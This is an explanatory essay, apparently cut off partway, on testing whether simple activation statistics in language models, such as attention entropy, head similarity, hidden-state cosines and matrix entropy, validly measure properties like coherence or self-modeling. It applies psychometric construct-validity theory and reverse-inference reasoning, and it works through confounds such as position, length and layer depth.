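# Do simple activation statistics measure cognitive properties of language models? How to test their construct validity

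## What activation statistics are and what it means for one to be valid

An activation statistic is a single number computed from a language model's internal activity as it processes text, such as the length of a vector, the entropy of a set of weights or the similarity of two patterns. Researchers use these statistics to compare models, choose layers and flag wrong answers. Some also use them to measure properties that nobody can observe directly, such as how coherent a chain of reasoning is or whether a model represents its own state. This last use raises the question of construct validity, which psychologists have long asked about their own tests. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measure as a measure of the property it is named after.

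The question matters in practice because recent papers draw conclusions from activation statistics and train models on them. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) prompted models to make a thousand numbered observations of their own processing. Llama 3.1 runs that used more "loop" vocabulary also tended to score higher on one activation statistic (r = 0.44 over 50 runs), which Dadfar took as evidence that self-reports can track internal states. In *StaRPO*, Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward for a different statistic, which they use to measure step-to-step coherence. Both statistics have one-line formulas, but it is harder to establish whether they support these interpretations.

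### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Qwen 2.5-32B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 has 32 layers in its version with 8 billion parameters and 80 in its version with 70 billion.

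A layer adds to a token's vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The residual stream $h_\ell$ is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added by layer $\ell$. Many papers call it the hidden state.

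The formula leaves out normalisation, which matters for statistics about length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses a widely used design in which each block receives a rescaled copy of the residual vector and adds its output to the original. The block therefore does not receive the vector's raw length as an input. The length still has an effect, because an addition of a given size changes a long vector less than a short one.

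Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For the token at position $t$, a head assigns a weight $a_{t,j}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $t$. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head takes a weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions and adds a projection of the result to the residual stream at $t$. The weights for a whole text form a square table with one row per token, called the head's attention pattern. Barez and colleagues point out that some architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, replace standard attention with a recurrent computation. A statistic defined on attention patterns has no direct counterpart in these architectures.

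### Six statistics and their formulas

The residual norm is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) length of the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer:

$$\|h_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i h_{t,i}^2}.$$

The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The vector (6, 8) points the same way and has norm 10, so the norm measures a vector's size regardless of its direction.

Attention entropy describes how widely a head spreads its weight when it processes one token:

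$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}.$$

With four visible tokens and an attention weight of 0.25 on each, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.17. As *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, values near zero mean concentrated attention, and values near the logarithm of the number of positions mean attention spread evenly. "Attention entropy" can refer to several quantities. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) defines a raw version, a version divided by the logarithm of the number of visible positions (1 and 0.12 in the two examples above), one that keeps only the largest weights, and one that keeps only the first 256 positions. The value also depends on whether the first token is counted, since that token often draws heavy weight whatever its content. For a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, *Contribution Weights*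 (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.

Head similarity compares two heads on the same text. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) unrolls each head's attention pattern into one long vector, takes the cosine of the two vectors and averages over prompts. The cosine is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row, (1, 0). If one head's second row is (1, 0) and the other's is (0, 1), the heads differ completely in the only choice open to them, and their similarity still comes out at 0.5. Some researchers compare the heads' outputs instead of their patterns, which gives a different number.

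The cosine between successive hidden states applies the same formula to neighbours in a sequence, $\cos(h_t, h_{t+1})$. For (1, 0) followed by (1, 1) it is 0.71, and for (1, 0) followed by (0, 1) it is 0. "Successive" usually refers to tokens, but *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes the cosine between adjacent layers for the same token. A related statistic compares the changes between states instead. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the angle between one change and the next, and calls it curvature. In *StaRPO*, Zhang and colleagues average the hidden states within each reasoning step and take the cosine between consecutive changes of those averages. Comparing states and comparing changes can give very different results. If the states are (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10,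 0), successive states have a cosine of 0.995, while the two changes point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

Lag-1 autocorrelation of norms is the correlation, across a text, between the norm at each token and the norm at the token before. Writing $n_t$ for $\|h_t\|_2$,

$$r_1 = \mathrm{corr}(n_t,\, n_{t-1}), \qquad t = 2,\dots,T.$$

Dadfar's autocorrelation, the statistic paired with the word "loop", is +1 for norms of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and −1 for norms of 100, 101, 100, 101, 100. These values fit the pairing poorly, because the series that repeats gets the lowest possible score and the steady climb gets the highest. The second series also counts against Dadfar's explanation that values near 1 mean consecutive activations of similar magnitude, since 100 and 101 are very similar. *StaRPO* also calls its cosine an "autocorrelation function", but that cosine depends only on the directions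 of changes, whereas Dadfar's statistic depends only on lengths.

Matrix entropy summarises all the token vectors in a text at once. Stack the vectors of $m$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $H$ and form $G = HH^\top$, the table of inner products between every pair of tokens. With $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ as the eigenvalues of $G$, the Shannon version in Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, is

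$$\mathrm{ME}(H) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give eigenvalues 1 and 1 and an entropy of 0.69. Two copies of (1, 0) give eigenvalues 2 and 0 and an entropy of zero. Entropy rises as the vectors spread over more directions, and *Layer by Layer* (2025) proves that a large effective rank, roughly the number of directions the vectors substantially use, implies a high entropy. Entropy also depends on the vectors' lengths. If (1, 0) in the first pair becomes (10, 0), the vectors are still at right angles, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06.

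### Why researchers use them

Activation statistics take little compute. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey methods for finding and altering the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. They observe that scoring components by magnitude requires no auxiliary classifier or backward pass, so it scales to large models. They recommend it only as a first screen. A large activation may have no effect on the output, for instance because a later layer cancels it.

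The statistics also need no labels. Checking whether an answer is true normally means looking it up, asking people or paying for another model to judge. A statistic from inside the model avoids that expense each time it is used, which Yeats and colleagues give as a main attraction of such methods for detecting false answers. *StaRPO* gives a similar reason for seeking a signal of reasoning quality that takes little enough computation to use throughout training and avoids the cost of a language model as judge.

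The names of statistics can also suggest an interpretation before anyone has collected evidence for it. "Entropy" suggests disorder, and "similarity" suggests redundancy or unity. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, label two patterns in attention traces "Attention Collapse" and "Attention Instability". *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) treats differences in matrix entropy between layers as differences in how informative the layers are. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B had high entropy at its first layer, so the method for choosing a layer needed an extra rule to keep the choice past the middle of the network. The rule is sensible engineering, but it would be unnecessary if high entropy were enough to show that a layer is informative.

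Many of these measures are ad hoc, chosen for one study without earlier validation. This is fine at the start of an investigation, as long as the interpretation remains a hypothesis. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tries both the layer with the highest attention entropy and the layer with the lowest, each under its own stated hypothesis about what the value might indicate. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses attention entropy to suggest ideas, and warns that a low value neither identifies what the model attends to nor implies better performance.

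### Constructs, proxies, reliability and validity

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is a construct, a property that a theory posits and that researchers must infer because they can't observe it directly. A score on a working memory test is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The test has high reliability if people who take it twice get nearly the same score.

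Suppose, as in an example from Scribbr's *Reliability vs Validity in Research*, that the memory test's scores also correlate strongly with reading comprehension, perhaps because the instructions are long. The test may then be consistently measuring reading. Reading ability is a confound, meaning something other than the construct that affects the score and varies with the construct among the people tested. This is a worse fault than that of a thermometer that is always one degree off, the standard example in Statistics How To's *Reliability and Validity in Research*. The thermometer does respond to temperature, and anyone with a second thermometer can correct it. It is unclear which quantity the memory test's score responds to, and there is no second test that everybody trusts.

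The standards of the American educational and psychological associations define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test ..." for their proposed uses (quoted in Bandalos, 2018, *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*). Not everyone in the field accepts this definition, but it is still useful because it makes validity a property of an interpretation rather than of a number. For example, the claim that attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight is true by definition, but the claim that it measures how confused the model is needs evidence.

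*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this framework to language models and lists the kinds of evidence that count: whether the test covers the whole construct, whether those who take it go through the expected operations, whether its parts relate to one another as the theory predicts, whether the score relates to other variables as the theory predicts, and what follows from using the scores in this way. The paper also shows how easily a construct defined for people can fail to apply to machines. A model may output "agree" for the questionnaire item "I worry about the future", but anxiety in humans presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body under threat, and researchers have not established any of these for current models.

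The same model on the same text gives practically the same activation statistic every time, so agreement between two such runs is weak evidence of reliability. Agreement across paraphrases, sampled answers or training runs is much stronger evidence. Even then, consistency can mislead. He et al. describe a model that stopped at around 900 words in each of ten attempts at a very long text, so its output length was consistent even though every attempt was too short.

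### Correct, predictive and valid

Papers often fail to distinguish three claims about a statistic: that the researcher computed it correctly, that it predicts something, and that it measures the property it is named after. Evidence for one claim may not show that the others are true.

Computing a statistic correctly requires care with the order of operations. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, warns against averaging attention patterns over a batch of samples before taking the entropy. If one sample puts all its attention on the first position and another puts all of it on the second, each has an entropy of zero, but the average of the two patterns has an entropy of 0.69. Averaging the patterns first never gives a lower result than averaging the entropies, and it usually gives a higher one. The same is true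 of averaging over heads, which some studies do deliberately to get one distribution per layer. Either order can be right, but a paper has to state which it used.

Researchers test claims of prediction most often, commonly with the AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Yeats and colleagues tested what three statistics for detecting "hallucinations" (false or otherwise defective answers) respond to. They wrote question-and-answer pairs in multiplication, historical dates and word counting, then damaged the answers by inserting a wrong number, substituting the answer to a different question, making the answer repeat itself with inconsistent numbers, or cutting it off early. They fed the finished texts to Llama 3.1 8B and computed matrix entropy and two related statistics. The hidden score is the average logarithm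 of the eigenvalues of $G$, and the attention score is the average logarithm of the weight that each token gives itself. The table shows AUROCs for the most severe damage of each kind, at the best-performing layer.

| Defect in the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history only | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
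| Wrong number, all subjects pooled | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to another question, pooled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Inconsistent repetition, pooled | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short, pooled | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Matrix entropy detected false answers to multiplication questions with an AUROC of 0.92, so a researcher who tested only multiplication could have concluded that it detects false answers in general. Pooling the subjects lowers the AUROC almost to chance, partly because matrix entropy differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. When the team compared each answer with copies in which they had shifted the number slightly, matrix entropy reached 0.96 even on the mildest errors, up from 0.55. So the internal activity does carry information about correctness in this setting, but the raw statistic mixes it with the subject of the question. The perfect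 score in the fifth row doesn't prove that matrix entropy measures incoherence, because every incoherent answer was also repetitive.

Predictive value can also depend on the model. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used how far the hidden state moves to predict whether an answer is correct. For the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, the cosine between successive tokens often did worse than chance, while a score based on plain distance did much better. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, cosine versions sometimes did as well or better.

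Claiming to measure a named property requires more than either, and *StaRPO* reports a first test of such a claim, that its cosine tracks coherence. Zhang and colleagues had a model solve an arithmetic puzzle in eight steps, had another model label three kinds of logical error, and checked whether errors were more frequent where the cosine was unusually low or unusually high. Answers that drifted off course were significantly associated with both extremes (p = 0.022 and 0.021), as were answers that skipped steps. Repetitive answers were associated only with high values. This is evidence of a connection, and more than many ad hoc statistics have. But the p-values do not measure how strong the connection is, and the pattern does not fit a scale on which higher values mean more coherence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by describing moderate values as healthy, yet the reward as they write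 it is a plain average with no penalty for high values.

Training with the reward improved reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of the smaller model's reasoning chains without detected errors rose from 23% under the standard method to 35%, though the training also used a second reward for stability. This may be enough for someone who only wants better reasoning, but it does not show that the number measures coherence, because a reward can improve reasoning for many other reasons, for example by discouraging rambling.

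To test that kind of claim, a researcher first states what the statistic should measure, precisely enough that some result would count against it. The researcher then looks for other things that change the statistic, such as position in the text, length, depth in the network and repetition. Once those are known, the researcher can choose baselines that lack the property and see whether they score differently, then check whether the statistic agrees with independent measures of the same property. Intervening on the model comes last because it takes the most work and its result is hard to interpret until the earlier questions are answered.

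## Stating what the number is supposed to measure

The claim "this statistic measures coherence" is hard to test as it stands, because almost any result is compatible with it. If the statistic is high for a well-argued essay, that seems to support the claim. If it is also high for a rambling essay, a defender can reply that the essay was coherent in some other sense. To test the claim, a researcher has to write out the steps between the number and the conclusion and say what result would refute each one.

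### From the number to the conclusion

Someone who argues that "the heads are similar, so the model is coherent" starts from a statistic, a high average cosine between attention patterns. They assume an internal process, that the heads are gathering the same information, and attribute a property, coherence, to the model. Somebody then draws a conclusion from that property, perhaps that the model's answers deserve trust.

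Heads with similar attention patterns can have different outputs, which weakens the step from the statistic to the process. A high cosine shows that the heads put weight on the same tokens, but each head transforms the vectors before averaging them. Suppose two heads attend only to the same token, and one adds (1, 0) to the residual stream while the other adds (−1, 0). Their patterns have a cosine of 1, but their outputs have a cosine of −1 and cancel. Comparing outputs would support this step better than comparing patterns. The researcher would also need to know how similar the heads are on text in general, since shared attention to the first token can raise the cosine whatever the text.

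Linking the process to the property requires a theory. Heads that gather the same information may keep the model to a single line of thought, in which case similarity should be high. But to write coherent text, a model must also keep track of the topic, the speaker and earlier claims at once, so perhaps the heads should specialise and similarity should be low. Both theories are plausible, so a researcher who hasn't chosen one in advance can explain either high or low similarity.

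How much support the last step needs depends on the conclusion. Lin argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that more ambitious claims should require more evidence. A model that sorts texts into categories may need only to be accurate and reliable, while a claim about the model's own psychology also needs evidence of construct validity. The same applies to activation statistics. Someone who uses head similarity to choose answers for a human to check needs to show only that those answers are wrong more often than others, but the conclusion that the model has a unified internal state depends on every step of the argument.

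Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the article that established the term, show with an example how an interpretation creates these obligations. Suppose that test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety also has to consider whether it measures academic ambition instead. Further results can help decide between the two explanations. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations are as important as the high ones, because they make the ambition explanation unlikely.

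### Three meanings of coherence

"Coherence" may mean that a text does not contradict itself, that it stays on topic, or that the model's internal state is stable while it processes the text. A text can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, "The shop opens at nine. It sells bread. It opens at ten" stays on topic but contradicts itself, and "The shop opens at nine. Copper conducts electricity" is consistent but changes the subject. A model repeating one word may have a very stable internal state, while a careful comparison of two opposing views may require the state to change a lot.

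| Meaning of coherence | Comparison that would test it | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | The same text with and without a contradictory sentence | Head similarity is the same for both, or a harmless edit changes it just as much |
| Staying on topic | The same text with a relevant or an irrelevant sentence | Head similarity does not fall when the subject changes |
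| Stable internal state | Runs whose states differ in stability on some other internal measure | Head similarity does not follow the other measure |

The list is not complete. In *StaRPO*, Zhang and colleagues included skipped steps among the errors they counted against coherence, and an argument can skip a step without contradicting itself, straying from its subject or making the internal state less stable.

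Cronbach and Meehl describe the same difficulty with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist uses the word for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. They conclude that anyone who proposes a measure must specify the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

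*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about measuring social concepts from text, turns this advice into a procedure. Before any modelling, the researcher writes a short definition of the construct, lists its parts, and lists other things likely to affect the score, such as topic, style and length. The researcher also collects examples that people in the field agree are high, low or borderline. Independent experts then examine how the measure ranks these examples and which cues seem to drive the ranking.

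For head similarity, the claim might be: "When Llama 3.1 8B reads two versions of an answer that differ in one sentence, in at least 70% of pairs the average cosine between head outputs in layers 10 to 20 is lower for the version with a contradiction. Replacing the same sentence with a consistent one of equal length has no such effect." The 70% threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it beforehand matters. The claim specifies the model, the layers, the comparison, the direction and the size of the effect, so several results could refute it, such as a rate near 50% or a finding that any edit lowers the similarity.

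### Three accounts of validity

Passing that test would be some evidence that head similarity measures freedom from contradiction. Psychologists disagree about what else is needed, and a researcher would have to collect different evidence under each of their three main accounts.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Scores can be interpreted as measuring the construct when they behave as the network predicts. For coherence, the network might predict that contradictions become more common as a task gets harder, that readers find contradictory answers less convincing, and that the number of contradictions depends little on the topic. To count as a measure of coherence, head similarity would have to follow all of these patterns. Confirmed predictions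 about very different things are stronger evidence than several confirmed predictions of the same kind.

Researchers can sometimes use the network to estimate limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance (the variation that isn't measurement noise) is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly involves creativity, they tentatively set the share due to creativity at 36% or more, which puts the true share between 36% and 84%. A researcher could do the same calculation for head similarity, with text length in place of arithmetic knowledge and readers' ratings of coherence in place of the laboratory task.

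When a prediction fails, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to revise the theory and keep the measure, but only if new data then support the revised theory. Without that condition, a researcher could defend any statistic by revising the theory after each failed prediction.

Cronbach and Meehl's account also allows a measure to become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt by touch. Thermometers proved more consistent than touch and gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists eventually explained why they worked. An activation statistic that disagreed with human ratings of coherence could in principle be right, but it would need a similar record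 of regularities to support it. Few measures have such a record, even in psychology. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that psychologists widely use the term "construct validity" but rarely do the work with networks that Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, developed a broader account in the late 1980s and restated it in 1995 in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He treats validity as a single overall judgment of the evidence for both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Researchers don't have to provide any one kind of evidence, but they have to defend leaving it out. Messick names two main threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and pick up things that don't belong to it, and most measures do some of both.

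Which variation is irrelevant depends on how the researcher defines the construct. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of the wider construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, a statistic that falls when a text goes off topic is contaminated as a measure of contradiction, but the fall may be appropriate if the statistic is meant to measure coherence in a wider sense.

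For Messick, the evidence about a score's validity also includes the consequences of using the score. This matters when researchers use a statistic as a training reward. If rewarding head similarity made a model repeat itself, the repetition would count against the interpretation of the statistic, provided it came from something the statistic missed or wrongly included. Harm with another cause would be a reason not to use the reward, but it would be little evidence about what the statistic measures.

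Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this as unnecessary. On their causal account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They also treat validity as a property of the test, whereas Messick treats it as a property of people's interpretations of the score. On their account, validation should therefore study how the attribute affects the score, and correlations with other attributes matter only if they help to reveal that process.

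Under the causal account, head similarity measures contradiction only if contradictions cause it to change, a condition that the other two accounts can leave out. When a model reads a finished text, a contradiction in the text can change the activations, as the condition requires. When a model writes the text, its activations help to produce the contradiction. Head similarity might then predict contradictions very well without measuring them, just as a barometer can help predict rain although it measures air pressure.

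If we define coherence as head similarity, the statistic measures coherence by definition, but it implies nothing about contradictions, topics or trust. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, makes a similar objection to classical test theory, which defines a person's "true score" as the score that the person would get on average. Every test then measures its own true score perfectly, so saying that it does is uninformative. The paper also argues against treating any correlation as measurement, because almost everything correlates with almost everything else to some extent, and all tests would then be valid.

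### Does the causal account ask too much of language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it does. The paper examines benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the claims about capabilities such as reasoning that researchers base on them. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways people associate with reasoning. Anyone who claims that the attribute exists needs strong evidence.

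Freiesleben considers three replies that a defender of the causal account might make. First, the defender might point to mechanistic interpretability, which traces behaviour to particular components inside a model. Freiesleben answers that its successes mostly concern narrow things, such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers. Second, the defender might accept that nobody can measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Third, the defender might say that a capability is just the behaviour itself. But good behaviour on one task doesn't cause good behaviour on another, so the account would no longer be causal and would become much like the network account, which Freiesleben prefers. Freiesleben also thinks Messick's approach gives too little help in deciding what a word like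 "reasoning" should mean.

The causal account still has much in its favor, because networks of correlations can give the expected results for the wrong reason. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers apply psychologists' statistical models of human abilities to benchmark scores, the "capabilities" they extract are often proxies for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a theory that predicts a correlation between reasoning and working memory will look correct across models of different sizes, whether or not the two have any special connection. A supporter of networks can reply that the network should include size and predict some correlations near zero, and Freiesleben does ask for the latter. But researchers found this problem by asking about causes.

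Lin also argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that favourable statistics about a questionnaire do not show what, if anything, its score refers to inside a model. Lin therefore considers the causal requirement especially important for language models.

Freiesleben's objection also applies less to some claims about activation statistics than to claims about benchmarks. Contradictions in a text plainly exist, so a statistic that is supposed to detect them while the model reads meets the first of Borsboom's conditions without any metaphysical argument. Researchers can also change a model's activations directly and observe the effect, which they can rarely do with people. The objection is strongest when the construct is a supposed feature of the model itself, such as self-modeling, because the causal account then requires evidence that is hard to get. But a claim that a model represents its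 own state is about what exists inside the model, and weakening the standard of evidence would change that claim.

### Reverse inference

A statistic that reliably rises when a process occurs may still be poor evidence that the process has occurred. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes this problem in brain imaging. Researchers commonly argue that if earlier studies found a brain area active when people used some mental process, and the area is active in a new study, then people in the new study are using that process. Poldrack calls this "reverse inference". It is invalid as a deduction because other processes may activate the same area. One of the paper's examples is a study of rats that found more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, while mothers suckled their pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded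 that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Writing $X$ for the process and $Z$ for the signal,

$$P(X\mid Z) = \frac{P(Z\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z\mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z\mid \text{not }X)\,P(\text{not }X)}.$$

Suppose that an activation statistic is high in 80% of runs in which a model examines its own processing and in 40% of other runs. If half of all runs involve self-examination, a high value raises the probability of self-examination from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If only one run in ten involves it, a high value raises the probability from 10% to 18%, so more than four out of five high values come from runs without self-examination.

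The evidence is weak mostly because the statistic is also high in 40% of other runs. If it were high in every self-examining run, the even prior would still rise only to 71%. Halving the rate in other runs to 20% would instead raise the prior to 80%, and cutting it to 5% would raise the prior to 94%. Yet a paper that reports the statistic only during self-examination omits this rate. The rate also depends on which other runs the researcher chooses. For example, arithmetic may rarely produce a high value, while long, repetitive reflections on the weather may often produce one.

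Poldrack estimated both rates for the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to the use of language. This is one of the best-known pairings of a brain area with a function. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there would therefore raise a 50% prior probability of language use to 69%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention.

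The remedies carry over to language models. Poldrack found that smaller regions were more selective. A cube 4 mm wide raised the odds by a factor of 4.5, and one 40 mm wide by only 1.7. A few heads in one layer may likewise be more informative than an average over the whole model, although a researcher who picks the best heads from hundreds has to test them again on new data. Poldrack also recommends choosing tasks that make the process likely and adding evidence from behaviour. He had to rely on other people's published experiments, whereas anyone with access to a model's activations can run it on thousands of texts of many kinds and count how often the statistic is high.

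### Criteria for model internals and embeddings

Researchers have so far applied validity criteria mainly to what models produce. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, and found recurring problems in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Freiesleben suggests in passing a demanding criterion for a model's internals. Interpretability would support realism about a capability such as reasoning if it found robust mappings between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that people associate with the capability. Lin proposes developing "computational analogs" of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that it works the same way in a model as in a person. For example, a computational analog of self-modeling might require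 a model to use information about its own state to control its output, but not to be conscious.

Li and colleagues come closest to activation statistics, because they study embeddings, the vectors a model produces to represent whole texts. Researchers often take the cosine between two embeddings and call it novelty, creativity or bias. Li and colleagues call this "measurement by renaming", and part of their argument is geometric. If the first number in a vector represents the construct and the second represents the topic, then (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have opposite values on the construct but a cosine of 0.98, because they have the same large topic value. The same can happen with cosines between hidden states.

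They also argue that learning from unlabelled text isn't guaranteed to separate the construct from everything else. Suppose two independent factors, coherence and topic, generate texts and follow the same bell curve. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors that each mix the old ones but are also independent and follow the same bell curve. With a suitable adjustment to the generating process, the new factors produce exactly the same texts, so a method that uses only the texts can't determine which pair is real. A researcher therefore needs labels or experiments to show that an embedding doesn't mix the factors, although the argument depends on this symmetry and doesn't prove that any particular embedding does.

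For this, Li and colleagues propose a set of checks on reliability, agreement with independent measures, differences between groups known to be high or low, and prediction of later outcomes. They give most weight to a check in two parts. The researcher first sees how well nuisance variables such as topic and length predict the score. The next step is to see whether the score $\hat C$ helps to predict an independent label $L$, often a human judgment, once the nuisance variables $Z_k$ are already in the equation:

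$$L_i = \alpha + \beta\,\hat C_i + \sum_k \delta_k Z_{k,i} + u_i.$$

If $\beta$ is close to zero, the score adds nothing to what length and topic already reveal.

They tried this on a score for gratitude, using texts that people had labelled for emotion. Features of topic, length and style accounted for 78% of the variance in the score. Adding the score to those features raised the AUROC for the human label from 0.966 to 0.983, so the score added some information that the features lacked. The 78% is less worrying than it may seem, because words such as "thanks" are both topic features and the main evidence of gratitude, and removing their influence would remove much of the construct. The measure's mistakes are more informative. It gave a high score to an insult that began with a sarcastic thank-you, as one would expect if it responds largely to the words.

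Li and colleagues also examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven gave thorough evidence of reliability, but only one gave equally thorough evidence that its measure agreed with an independent one, and none fully showed that its score was distinct from nuisance variables. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues do not report checking whether a second reader would classify the papers the same way. They also ran only two of their own five checks on the gratitude score.

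Their most useful proposal for activation statistics is to subtract a baseline. The researcher rewrites each text to remove the construct while keeping everything else, computes the score for both versions, and reports the difference. Yeats and colleagues did much the same when they compared each answer with copies containing shifted numbers. Changing a digit leaves the rest of the text alone, but a contradiction is harder to remove without also changing the text's length or the position of later words, either of which can change the statistic by itself.

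## How position, length and depth move the numbers

Adding a sentence to a text changes its attention entropy whatever the sentence is about, because every later token has more tokens to attend to. Position in the text, text length and depth in the network all change activation statistics mechanically, and these shifts can be larger than the effect a researcher is looking for. Most have simple remedies, though some remedies introduce new errors.

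### Entropy and the number of visible tokens

A head's entropy is highest when it spreads its weight evenly over all $n$ visible tokens, which gives an entropy of $\log n$. This maximum is 2.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over 16 tokens and 6.93 over 1,024. An entropy of 4 is equivalent to attending evenly to about 55 tokens, which is impossible at position 16 and fairly concentrated at position 1,024. Averaging over a text doesn't remove this effect, because longer texts have more late tokens, where the maximum is higher. For a head that always attends evenly, the average is 1.92 in a 16-token text and 5.94 in a 1,024-token text.

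This growth is easy to mistake for a loss of ability. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) partly attributes models' poor performance on long inputs to a rise in unnormalised attention entropy, which it equates with less focus on relevant information. Attention may well become less focused on long inputs, but raw entropy can rise even when it doesn't. If a head always puts half its weight on the one relevant token and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 2.05 over 16 tokens and 4.16 over 1,024, although the relevant token gets the same share of attention in both. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models on the same 300 examples at each of two fixed lengths. It also cautions that low entropy does not establish that the attended tokens are relevant.

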